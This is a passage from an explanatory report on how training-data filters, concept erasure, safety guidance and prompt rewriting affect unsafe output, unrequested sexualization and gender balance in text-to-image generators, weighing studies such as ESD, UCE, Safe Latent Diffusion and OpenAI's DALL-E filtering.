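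Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones (lower is better), was 28.1 for the 0% corpus and 27.9 for the unfiltered one. Scores for fit to the prompt and for appeal also stayed about the same. But this filter deleted only 1.2% of the pictures, and the scores cover a broad mix of everyday scenes. A filter that deleted many more pictures of people could make generated people look worse without changing such averages much.

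### What remains after filtering

The 16.6% that remained with no flagged training images is harder to explain. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers built a stricter corpus using only pictures that all four judges rated safe. This removed another 15% of the pictures, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. They also tried 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe, and the rate rose to 23.1%.

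Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. A model that has learned to draw knives, blood and people, for example, may be able to combine them into a violent scene. Much of the remainder is non-sexual content of this kind, with nudity and other sexual content accounting for 5.1 of the 16.6 points.

The researchers also argue that overlooked images are too rare to matter, since at least two of the other three judges flagged only 1.0% of the pictures in the 0% corpus. That argument is weak because a share of 1.2% added four points in their own experiment. The stricter corpus is better evidence, and it suggests that overlooked images explain perhaps three points, leaving most of the remainder unexplained.

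Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, can further reduce the unsafe outputs that remain after filtering. With it, a prompt for a nude passes less sexual information to the generator. The table shows the share of unsafe outputs when the researchers retrained the generator with different text encoders.

| Text encoder | 0% unsafe training images | 1.2% unsafe training images |
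|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Friedrich and colleagues report that Safe-CLIP lowers the rate by 42% compared with T5-Gemma. The reduction is 35% compared with ordinary CLIP, which is a fairer comparison because it has the same design as Safe-CLIP. That is still slightly more than filtering achieved with any of the three encoders, and the two methods work together. A developer who wants to replace the encoder has to decide early, because a generator learns to follow one particular encoder during training.

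Later training can undo much of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned each model on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe. The unsafe rate of the model trained without unsafe images rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The rate of the model trained with 9.6% unsafe images rose by 5.8 points, narrowing the gap between them from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

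Fine-tuning plausibly raised the rate by making the generator better at drawing in general, including what adversarial prompts request. Damage to the pictures could also have contributed, because the training was very long for such a small set, and in a later experiment with Safe-CLIP the same schedule damaged the pictures so badly that the judge flagged the defects. But such damage is probably not the main cause, since a much shorter run also raised the 0% model's rate by 8.7 points.

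### Prompts that asked for nothing unsafe

On the 1,000 safe prompts, by contrast, the 0% model produced 12 unsafe pictures, the 1.2% model nine, the 5% model ten and the 9.6% model five. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe training images affect the output only for adversarial prompts and are "invisible to benign users".

If that held for image generators in general, filtering would not reduce unrequested sexualization. It would also be hard to blame pornography in the training data for the sexualized images of women that audits got from neutral prompts. However, the experiment may have been unable to detect the problem, an interpretation of its design that Friedrich and colleagues do not propose.

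The captions are the most important difference from LAION. In at least two of the three datasets, machines had written detailed new captions for the AI-generated pictures. If a caption describes nudity explicitly, a model can learn to draw nudity only when a prompt mentions it. In LAION, an innocent word such as "Latina" can be the caption of a pornographic picture, so a model can learn to draw nudity when a user types that word. The experiment largely removed this cause of unrequested sexualization. The corpus of real photographs did not bring it back, because its captions were also machine-written and the researchers trained only a 0% version.

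The safe prompts were also not designed to test pictures of women. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts produced a woman, and unsafe training images raised the rate of nudity in those pictures from 1% to 5%. That fivefold increase would add only four unsafe pictures to a total of about ten, too few to distinguish from chance. A comparison of two models with 1,000 prompts each would miss even a doubling of the overall rate, from 1% to 2%, slightly more than half the time.

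Finally, the four classifiers check for unsafe content, but much unrequested sexualization is milder. All four might rate an image of a nurse in a low-cut uniform as safe, even though the user did not want a sexualized image.

The result counts against the broader worry that unsafe training images affect generated pictures of every kind. With descriptive captions, a training set that was nearly a tenth unsafe had no visible general effect. To test unrequested sexualization, researchers could train a generator on web pictures with their original alt-text, once with the sexual images and once without. They could then request "a woman" and "a man" from various countries and have people rate how sexualized the results are.

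### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest available evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data with adult images filtered out. It generated much less nudity than version 1.4 for "body" prompts, but it also used a different text encoder, which may account for some of the difference.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said the filter was meant to protect children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him telling users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A generator that has learned both can combine them, and a company can't control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues supports the premise that generators can combine concepts they learned separately, but it also suggests that a filter reduces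 the risk without eliminating it.

Many users objected. Creative Bloq quoted some who called the model "nerfed" or argued that users should decide whether to make sexual images. Another complained that the filter reacted to every other classical painting. Some of the anger was about other changes in version 2.0, which also made it harder to imitate particular artists or depict celebrities. Fortune (2022) reported that those changes came from how the model encoded text and data, not from deleting artists' work. Complaints about the new version are therefore weak evidence about the filter alone.

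According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), a more varied dataset improved version 2.0's pictures of buildings and landscapes. But LAION's NSFW filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives, trained the model further on the newly filtered data and released it as version 2.1. The company says that the looser filter still removed adult content and that version 2.1 drew better anatomy and hands.

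A filter that removes pornography should have little effect on pictures of ordinary people, so a sharp drop in those pictures suggests many false positives. Stability AI didn't publish separate numbers for women and men.

Version 2.1 also produced the images of women from Venezuela and Colombia that received high "sexy" scores, so filtering out adult content did not prevent milder sexualization. One likely reason is that the filter kept swimwear advertisements and glamour portraits, which are suggestive but not pornographic. A filter strict enough to remove those too would delete an even larger number of harmless pictures of women.

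A later version has not solved the problem either. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compared faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Asian woman". In both versions, women had more bare skin than men around the neck, shoulders and cleavage. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no measurements, so the comparison shows that the pattern persisted but not whether it weakened.

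### Why filters delete more pictures of women

A filter can delete more pictures of women than of men for two reasons. The web may contain more sexual pictures of women, in which case even a perfect filter would delete more of them. The classifier may also mistake harmless pictures for sexual ones more often when they show women.

The audit by Leu and colleagues measured the second effect. The worst classifier they tested wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the photographs of women in one web collection. LAION supplied that classifier alongside LAION-5B, and Stability AI probably used it to filter the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stability AI says in the model card for version 2.1 that it used LAION's NSFW detector, but neither the audit nor the model card confirms that they are the same program.

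Women made up 36% of the people in that collection who were clearly a woman or a man, counting each picture once. Deleting the harmless pictures that the classifier flagged would lower their share to 32%. The effect depends heavily on the pictures. In MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the same classifier flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men. Deleting those pictures would lower the women's share only from 31% to 30%.

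The mistakes also varied with apparent age and skin tone. The classifier flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people who looked 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% of those who looked 30 to 64. It flagged 8.4% of the pictures of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those with darker skin. It flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with women. Filtering with this classifier could therefore leave a corpus with larger shares of older people, darker-skinned people and men. However, the dark-skinned group was small, and the age difference may partly reflect more young women in the pictures.

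Commercial classifiers seem to have similar problems. In 2021, two Guardian journalists tested tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs of people in underwear, exercising or having medical examinations. The Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) recounts that Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a 96% score for "raciness" and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a picture of a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence.

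A Microsoft executive replied that the company's initial investigation did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women. The journalists did not test a random sample or publish error rates, so their examples can't settle the dispute. But one of their demonstrations showed the tool reacting to a bra rather than to how much skin was visible. A male journalist with a bare chest scored below 22%, but he scored 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when he held it beside him.

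The complaint about classical paintings also has some support. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes. All three wrongly flagged some of the works as unsafe, and two did so significantly more often when the nude was a woman.

### DALL-E 2 and the missing women

OpenAI's 2022 account of DALL-E 2 gives the clearest evidence of how such a filter changes a generator. The company trained classifiers to detect sexual and violent images, starting with a few hundred examples of each. It then searched its training data for difficult cases and had people label them.

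OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly everything, accepting many false positives, because it reasoned that a model can learn something new later but can't easily forget. The filters removed about 5% of hundreds of millions of pictures, and most of the removed pictures did not violate the company's rules.

To check the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content when prompted for it. But it also generated almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", for which the unfiltered model had generated a smaller majority of men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

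Those percentages alone can't explain the result for "a ceo". If women made up 30% of the chief executives in the training pictures, deleting 14% of the women and 6% of the men would leave 28%. The filters may have deleted a far larger share of female executives than of women in general, or guidance may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI did not say how many pictures it compared, so the example may also be extreme.

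The company could not simply put the deleted pictures back, so it gave greater weight to some of those that remained. It trained a second classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to estimate the probability f that a given picture came from the unfiltered one. The weight of each picture is

w = f / (1 − f)

During training, the program multiplies the picture's error by w. A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the picture twice.

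Suppose a dataset has 600 pictures of men and 400 of women, and the filter removes 5% of the men and 20% of the women. That leaves 570 men and 320 women, so the women's share falls from 40% to 36%. A classifier that notices only gender would compare those shares:

- For a picture of a woman, f = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.36) ≈ 0.53, so w ≈ 1.11.
- For a picture of a man, f = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.64) ≈ 0.48, so w ≈ 0.94.

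The weighted totals are about 356 for women and 534 for men, which restores the women's share to 40%. Only the ratio between the two weights affects the mix, so weights of 1.25 and 1.05 would work equally well. They are also easier to check, since 320 × 1.25 is 400 and 570 × 1.05 is about 600.

This method works only if the classifier is not too accurate. A perfect classifier would learn exactly which pictures the filter deletes, so all the surviving pictures would look equally typical of the filtered dataset. They would then get the same weight, and the weighting would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad groups such as women but could not reproduce the filter.

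After the company fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model's pictures for the affected prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's. The changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" in the captions shrank from 14% and 6% to about 1% each, with one word slightly more common and the other slightly less. (The post reverses the order of the two words when it gives these results, so it is unclear which became more common.) The word counts are only a rough check, but the weights were based on the pictures alone, so the method did not directly optimize the counts.

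Reweighting only restores the original imbalance. In the example, women return to 40%, not 50%, and the model should go back to drawing mostly male chief executives. It also cannot recover what the deleted pictures showed. If a filter removes many harmless photographs of women playing sports, giving extra weight to the remaining pictures of women may restore women's share of the data while still showing them playing sports less often than before.

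For its next generator, DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this let the company use more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI attributed that bias both to the many sexualized pictures of women on the web and to what the classifier may have learned. A looser filter probably lets in more suggestive pictures too, so OpenAI had to rely more on other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse some requests.

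### Other filters with the same effect

A filter can remove more pictures of women even when it doesn't look for sexual content. *Who's in and who's out?* applied the usual CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind DataComp. The study kept the 30% of pairs whose picture and text matched best according to CLIP, as DataComp's developers had done.

Among 11,000 pictures with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The women's share fell from 41% to 38%, nearly as much as in the worked example, although this filter scores only how well a caption fits its picture. The filter was especially likely to drop pictures of older women and younger men. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" were also kept less often than those with other identity terms. An NSFW filter would remove some of the same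 captions, because many sexual identity terms in LAION appear with pornography.

Captions with Asian or Latino terms, by contrast, were more likely to survive filtering if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men. Filtering could thus leave fewer women in the corpus overall, but a larger share of them would be women whose ethnic labels often accompany sexual pictures on the web. The researchers caution that CLIP may not cause every difference, because some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt-text.

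DataComp's developers had already removed text that a classifier flagged as sexual, but the researchers still found sexually explicit text in 211 of the 400,000 pairs whose websites they could categorize. At that rate, the full CommonPool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain nearly seven million such pairs. The CLIP filter let through 11 of the 211, which suggests a few hundred thousand in the full filtered corpus, though an estimate based on 11 cases is very rough. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers checked only English text from websites already categorized as NSFW and did not look at the pictures.

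## Erasing or suppressing concepts in a trained model

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who finds a problem afterwards must retrain the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the filtered training run behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. That model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts from the 4,703 prompts in I2P, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

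Changing an existing generator is much cheaper than training a new one. Concept erasure alters the model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and steer each picture as the generator makes it. Both approaches can greatly reduce nudity, and versions of both can balance the genders shown in pictures of a given job. There is much less evidence that they stop a generator from putting women in revealing clothes, because most tests measure only nudity.

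### Training a model to avoid a concept

The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures. It uses two copies of the generator, one frozen and one in training. At each step, the training copy makes a partly finished picture of the concept. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with no prompt. The program then combines the two predictions into a target for the training copy:

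target = e(no prompt) − h[e(concept) − e(no prompt)]

The term in brackets is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the predicted noise. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference, while ESD subtracts h times the difference. At h = 0, "nudity" would have no more effect than a blank prompt. At h = 1, the word pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as it used to pull towards it. Guidance then multiplies this push, so asking for nudity at a guidance scale of 7.5 pushes the picture away from it 7.5 times as hard as at a scale of 1, as long as the blank-prompt prediction stays the same.

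The formula comes from a statement about probabilities:

new p(image) ∝ old p(image) / [old p(concept | image)]^h

Suppose the original model gives one picture a 90% probability of showing nudity and another a 1% probability. At h = 1, the first picture becomes 90 times less likely, relative to the second, than it was in the original model.

The effect also depends on which weights the developer trains. The cross-attention layers feed the prompt into the image, while the other layers shape the image regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend training only the cross-attention layers to erase an artist's style, because the change then applies mainly when the artist's name is in the prompt. For nudity they train the other layers, since a generator can produce it even when the prompt contains no reference to it. This version is therefore more relevant to unrequested sexualization.

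*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the need for this. With a different training target, changing only the cross-attention layers reduced nudity significantly more than the cross-attention version of ESD did. That version's weakness may therefore come from its training target rather than from the layers it changes.

Training takes 1,000 steps with one picture each. At h = 1, the number of I2P pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Higher values of h removed more nudity, but an image classifier then recognized ten ordinary objects, such as churches and golf balls, less often in the model's pictures.

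| Strength (h) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removes about half of the nudity that was left, at nearly five times the damage.

The method can be imprecise when it erases objects. When the researchers erased one of the ten objects at a time, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from an average of 78% to 63%. Yet the classifier still recognized a church in 54% of the pictures from the model with churches erased, down from 74% before the erasure. That model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building.

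### Editing the weights in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), changes only two sets of matrices in the cross-attention layers. One set converts each word's embedding into "keys", which determine where in the picture the word applies, and the other converts it into "values", which determine what the word contributes there.

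The developer lists some words to edit and others to protect. For each edited word, the developer also chooses a new output v. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimizes

Σ(edited words) |Wc − v|² + Σ(protected words) |Wc − W_old c|²

The first sum is small when the edited words produce their new outputs, and the second is small when the protected words still produce their old ones. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

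W = [Σ v cᵀ + Σ W_old c cᵀ] × [Σ c cᵀ + Σ c cᵀ]⁻¹

In each bracket, the first sum covers the edited words and the second covers the protected ones. To suppress nudity, the developer sets v to the old output for a blank prompt, so "nudity" no longer adds anything.

UCE reduced nudity on I2P by 49%, compared with 64% for the stronger version of ESD, but UCE altered ordinary pictures about half as much. It could also erase up to 100 artists' styles at once with little loss of quality, but at 500 the generator's pictures deteriorated badly and no longer matched their prompts well.

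### Steering away from unsafe content

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues proposed alongside I2P, leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a third noise prediction at each step, for a text that lists 20 unwanted things, including "sexual" and "nudity":

e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt) − m(e(unsafe) − e(no prompt))]

The last term pushes the picture away from the unsafe text. The program sets m separately for each number in the prediction, and makes it zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the picture towards the unsafe content, so a harmless picture should change little. In all but the strongest setting, the push begins after several steps, once the overall composition has formed.

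The method needs no training, but the extra prediction increases the computing needed for each picture by roughly half. Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on I2P with ten pictures per prompt.

| Setting | Inappropriate pictures, all categories | Inappropriate pictures, "sexual" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 39% | 35% |
| Weak | 29% | 23% |
| Medium | 19% | 14% |
| Strong | 13% | 9% |
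| Maximum | 9% | 6% |

The true rates at the maximum setting may be close to zero, because the classifiers' false alarm rate was about as high as the rates in the bottom row.

The method also reduced the differences between countries in the test with "body" prompts. At the strong setting, the rate of nudity for Japan fell from over 75% to 12%, and the average for 50 countries fell from 35% to 9%. Countries with more nudity before still tended to have more afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52), so the association between country and nudity weakened but did not disappear.

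Schramowski and colleagues also say that people slightly preferred the pictures made with the safety guidance, but their figures don't establish this. About 63% of ratings judged those pictures equal or better in quality, and the other 37% favoured the originals. Without the number of ties, we can't tell which set people preferred.

### Comparing the methods

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same prompts and the same version of Stable Diffusion. For example, ESD removed 83% of the nudity in its own paper's tests but 64% in the UCE paper's tests.

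The ranking of the methods can also differ between papers. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) counted 291 exposed body parts after concept ablation (another fine-tuning method) and 372 after UCE. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), UCE did better, with nudity in 3.4% of pictures compared with 9.3% for concept ablation. In the same paper, ESD's rate also ranged from 5.3% to 0.2%, depending on how confident the detector had to be before it counted a picture.

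Several teams have therefore built common tests:

- *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts, including celebrities and art styles as well as sexual content. No method came first on all six of its criteria.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror. Methods that erased more often produced worse pictures overall.
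- Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, put 12 methods on a public leaderboard for nudity and found the same kind of trade-off.

The leaderboard is recent, but its base model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. The leaderboard's developers plan to add version 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, which are also several years old. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about the generators people use now.

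Some newer methods have results on newer models. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) reports that its method had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures on four of five sets of prompts when tested on Z-Image, a more recent open generator. Scores for harmless prompts stayed close to the original model's. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an edit to the cross-attention layers that removed more nudity than UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also worked on Stable Diffusion XL. *EAR* (2025) extends erasure to Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, with only 50 training steps. These results come from the methods' own developers, and the disagreements over ESD and UCE are a reason to wait for independent tests before ranking the newer methods.

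Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a generator's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. If one feature corresponds to nudity, a developer can turn it down during generation without retraining the model. The leaderboard includes two such methods, SAeUron and Concept Steerers. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same idea to gender.

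Erased concepts can often be recovered, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) and other work since ESD have shown, although ESD's developers wrote that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights. Recovery matters less for unrequested sexualization than for deliberate misuse, because a user who wants an ordinary picture isn't trying to bring the concept back.

### What nudity tests miss

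These tests don't measure unrequested sexualization well. A method can do well on I2P by blocking sexual images for people who probably wanted them, and the results don't show how it would change the images generated from a prompt like "a photo of a woman".

Defining success is also a problem. When Schramowski and colleagues used the medium setting on nudes, the generator could produce a bikini instead, and only the stronger settings produced something like a dress. Under a test that counts only exposed genitals, the bikini would be a complete success, but a user who asked for a portrait of an engineer and got one in a bikini would not consider the problem solved.

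Other tests have the opposite fault and count skin that isn't sexual. Of the 1,234 exposed body parts that *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* lists for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 391 were female breasts and 330 were armpits. A method could lower that total by more than a quarter just by covering armpits.

Chen and colleagues try to separate the two with a measure of how precisely a method targets genitals:

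precision = share of exposed genitals removed − share of other exposed body parts removed

A method that removes 90% of exposed genitals and 30% of other exposed parts scores 60 points, the difference between the two. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to block pornography without changing pictures of swimmers. But a method can score high and still leave revealing clothes in place, which is a problem if the concern is unrequested sexualization. The right amount of skin depends on the prompt, which neither measure takes into account.

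Erasing "nudity" changes what the generator does with that word and related ones, but it doesn't directly change what the generator associates with "woman". A developer who uses UCE might put "woman" on the protected list to avoid damaging ordinary pictures. ESD's broader version may have a wider effect, because it changes layers that affect every prompt. However, a model can stop drawing nudes and still dress and pose women differently from men.

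Erasing a concept can also leave related concepts intact or affect others. In an example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "car" did not erase "red car", while erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. By analogy, erasing "nudity" could leave "lingerie" untouched and still alter pictures of swimmers. *Beyond Text Prompts* warns that methods that learn from example pictures may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. It adds that most benchmarks reveal little about how well a model still draws things that resemble the erased concept.

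### The effect on pictures of women

Erasure may affect women and men differently. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) compared several methods and found that nearly all removed more female nudity than male nudity. The paper attributes this to Stable Diffusion mostly drawing women for the prompt "nudity", so the methods learn to remove female nudity. ESD's developers, however, checked images by hand and found that both ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had completely removed male genitals. Both findings could be true if the male nudity remaining in the 2024 comparison was mostly bare chests.

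Removing more female nudity could help close the gap that audits found between women and men. But if the model associates nudity with being a woman, suppressing nudity could also make it generate fewer women. Suppose the original model gives a picture of a clothed woman a 2% probability of matching "nudity" and a similar picture of a man 0.5%. If the effect of ESD at h = 1 spread fully to ordinary prompts, the odds of drawing a woman would fall by a factor of four, so an even split would become 20% women. The real effect should be much smaller, because ESD trains only on the prompt "nudity". Still, something similar happened when OpenAI filtered the data for DALL-E 2. Generating "a person" before and after the edit would be an easy way to check for the effect.

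FID, the usual measure of image quality, could miss such a change because it averages over many everyday scenes. ESD at h = 1 scored slightly better on FID than the original model. Its developers suggest this may be because the real photographs used for comparison contain no nudity.

### Repairing only the affected region

In *Focus-N-Fix*, Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, define over-sexualization as a picture that is much more sexual than its prompt intends. In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nude female torsos for the prompt "a statue of a mermaid". They treat this as a defect in part of the picture, like a hand with too many fingers, and train the generator to fix that part while leaving the rest alone.

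They started with 50,000 neutral prompts that tended to produce over-sexualized pictures. For each prompt, the original model makes a reference picture, and a classifier for explicit content estimates how sexual it is. The program traces which pixels contributed most to the classifier's score and marks that region. The model in training then makes its own picture from the same prompt and the same starting noise, and the program adjusts it to increase

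R(new picture) − β × (difference from the reference picture outside the marked region)

R is the classifier's score with the sign reversed, so a less explicit picture gets a higher reward. The second term penalizes changes elsewhere, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training changes only a small LoRA adapter. Afterwards, the generator runs as usual, without the classifier or the marked regions.

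The researchers tested the result on 100 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made overly sexual pictures. Eleven people compared each new picture with the original, and a change counted only if it won by a clear margin of votes. DRaFT is the same kind of training without the penalty for changes elsewhere. Reward guidance uses the classifier to steer each picture without any training.

| Method | Less sexualized | More sexualized | New defects or worse fit to the prompt |
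|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Reward guidance, marked region only | 51% | 6% | 27% |
| Reward guidance | 48% | 3% | 42% |

The difference between 69% and 63% is small for 100 prompts. Focus-N-Fix's larger advantage is that it did less damage to the rest of the picture. In one example, DRaFT's new picture showed a bikini that didn't fit the prompt.

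This is the best evidence so far that a developer can reduce unrequested sexualization in a finished model, because the prompts were neutral and people judged the results. But a picture judged "less sexualized" may still be unacceptable, and about three in ten showed no clear improvement. The main results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the team chose because it so often makes unsafe pictures from neutral prompts, though they also show examples from Stable Diffusion XL and an internal model.

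The classifier limits what the method can fix. If it responds to bare skin but not to a suggestive pose, training won't correct the pose. A pose also involves the whole body, so it is harder to repair within a small region. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless pictures of women, as several NSFW classifiers do, training will change those too. The researchers tested over-sexualization only on pictures that were already too sexual, so their ratings can't show how often training alters harmless ones. A separate test with more than 1,600 general prompts found that Focus-N-Fix preserved the fit between picture and prompt better than DRaFT, but it didn't measure this separately for pictures of women.

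### Evening out gender

The methods for suppressing nudity can also change who appears for a job, with a different target. To balance "doctor" with UCE, the developer sets the word's new output to

v = W_old[c(doctor) + a₁c(woman) + a₂c(man)]

This keeps the meaning of "doctor" and adds some "woman" or "man". Since the right amounts differ between jobs, the program finds them by trial. It generates test pictures, uses CLIP to count the women and men, adjusts a₁ and a₂, recalculates the matrices and tries again. Once a job is within five percentage points of the target, the program moves it to the protected list. (The published pseudocode subtracts the target share from the current share, which would make the imbalance worse unless the step size is negative.)

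The protected list matters because related words share parts of their embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "doctor" at (1, 0), "teacher" at (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). Editing "doctor" with the smallest possible change to the matrix would also move "teacher" 80% as far and "nurse" 60% as far. Protecting "teacher" would keep it in place, but "nurse" would then move 47% as far in the opposite direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so words are easier to separate, but those missing from the list can still shift. *MIST* (2024) criticizes this kind of editing because debiasing one job, such as "firefighter", involved a list of 225 professions to protect, which is hard to compile by hand.

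Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on 35 professions, with 250 pictures of each. Their measure of imbalance, which is 0 for an even gender split and 1 if everyone has the same gender, fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on average. That is equivalent to moving from a split of about 84/16 to one of 61/39. An earlier editing method without a protected list reached 0.44. The result may overstate UCE's effect somewhat, because CLIP labelled the pictures used both to tune the edits and to evaluate them.

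Balancing one trait can also unbalance another. The researchers found that 48% of the pictures for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% of those for "a native american person". Adding Native American people to pictures of a job to improve racial balance could therefore increase the share of men. Words that aren't on any list also carry associations. The prompt "person" gave an even split between men and women, but 88% of the pictures for "successful person" showed men.

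*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) uses guidance instead. When a prompt contains a job from a lookup table, the program randomly steers the picture either towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with equal odds. Users can change the odds, for example to match the mix in the real workforce.

The test used 250 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for each of more than 150 occupations. After the correction, the median share of women was within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Individual jobs varied more, and "dishwasher" was especially difficult because the model often drew the machine. Instructions for nonbinary people gave unreliable results. The correction also relies on a lookup table, so it does nothing for a prompt that the table doesn't recognize.

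A developer can also change a model's weights so that it produces a chosen demographic mix. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to match set proportions across many pictures. They balanced gender and race while setting age to 75% young and 25% old.

*BiasIG* tested this method alongside Fair Diffusion and one other on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found their effects limited and uneven across traits. The Fair Diffusion paper reported a much more favourable result, but it measured only gender and used a single kind of prompt for jobs already in its table. *BiasIG* covers more traits but uses only eight pictures per prompt, so it is better evidence about average performance than about any particular job.

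*Embedding Arithmetic* found that FLUX, a newer model, still showed severe gender imbalances for "carpenter" and "judge". Changing the prompt's embedding, without any training, made the people in its pictures more varied in gender and race while keeping the occupation recognizable.

No method has yet been shown to be best. *FairImagen* (2025) compares fine-tuning, changes to the prompt and edits made during generation, and concludes that the best choice depends on the application. Smith and colleagues say that the field has no standard benchmark for these corrections, that researchers often choose measures that hide damage elsewhere, and that the code for some important methods isn't available.

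None of these corrections changes how the generator depicts the women it adds. If it sexualizes 5% of its pictures of women and none of its pictures of men, raising women's share from 10% to 50% would increase sexualized pictures from 0.5 to 2.5 per hundred. The rise would probably be smaller for jobs with distinctive work clothes, but a developer who balances gender should also measure clothing and pose.

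UCE's formula might help with that as well, since it accepts any attribute that can be put into words. A developer could add the attribute "in everyday clothes" to the word "woman" and measure skin exposure instead of counting genders. Gandikota and colleagues tried the formula only on gender and race. Extending it to clothing would require a target for how much skin is appropriate, and a fixed edit to "woman" would also affect prompts such as "a woman swimming", where the user wants a swimsuit.

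## Rewriting the prompt before the image is made

Prompt rewriting changes the request instead of the model. A rule or a language model adds details to the user's prompt, and the generator receives only the new text. Because the rewriter handles each prompt separately, it can specify a swimsuit for a swimmer and a shirt for an office worker.

Developers have mostly used rewriting to vary the gender and race of the people in pictures. It works best when each picture gets its own specific description, and vague requests for diversity are much less reliable. There is hardly any evidence on whether rewriting reduces sexualization.

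### One prompt, step by step

In its system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI gives the example "A portrait of a veterinarian". The user types this into ChatGPT, which reads it together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. The request names a job but doesn't describe the person, so ChatGPT adds a description. It might write "a photo of a middle-aged Indian woman in green scrubs, examining a puppy in a bright clinic", and DALL·E 3 receives that text in place of the original. If another user types the same request, ChatGPT might describe an elderly white man with a parrot.

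The share of women in the pictures then depends mainly on the rewriter:

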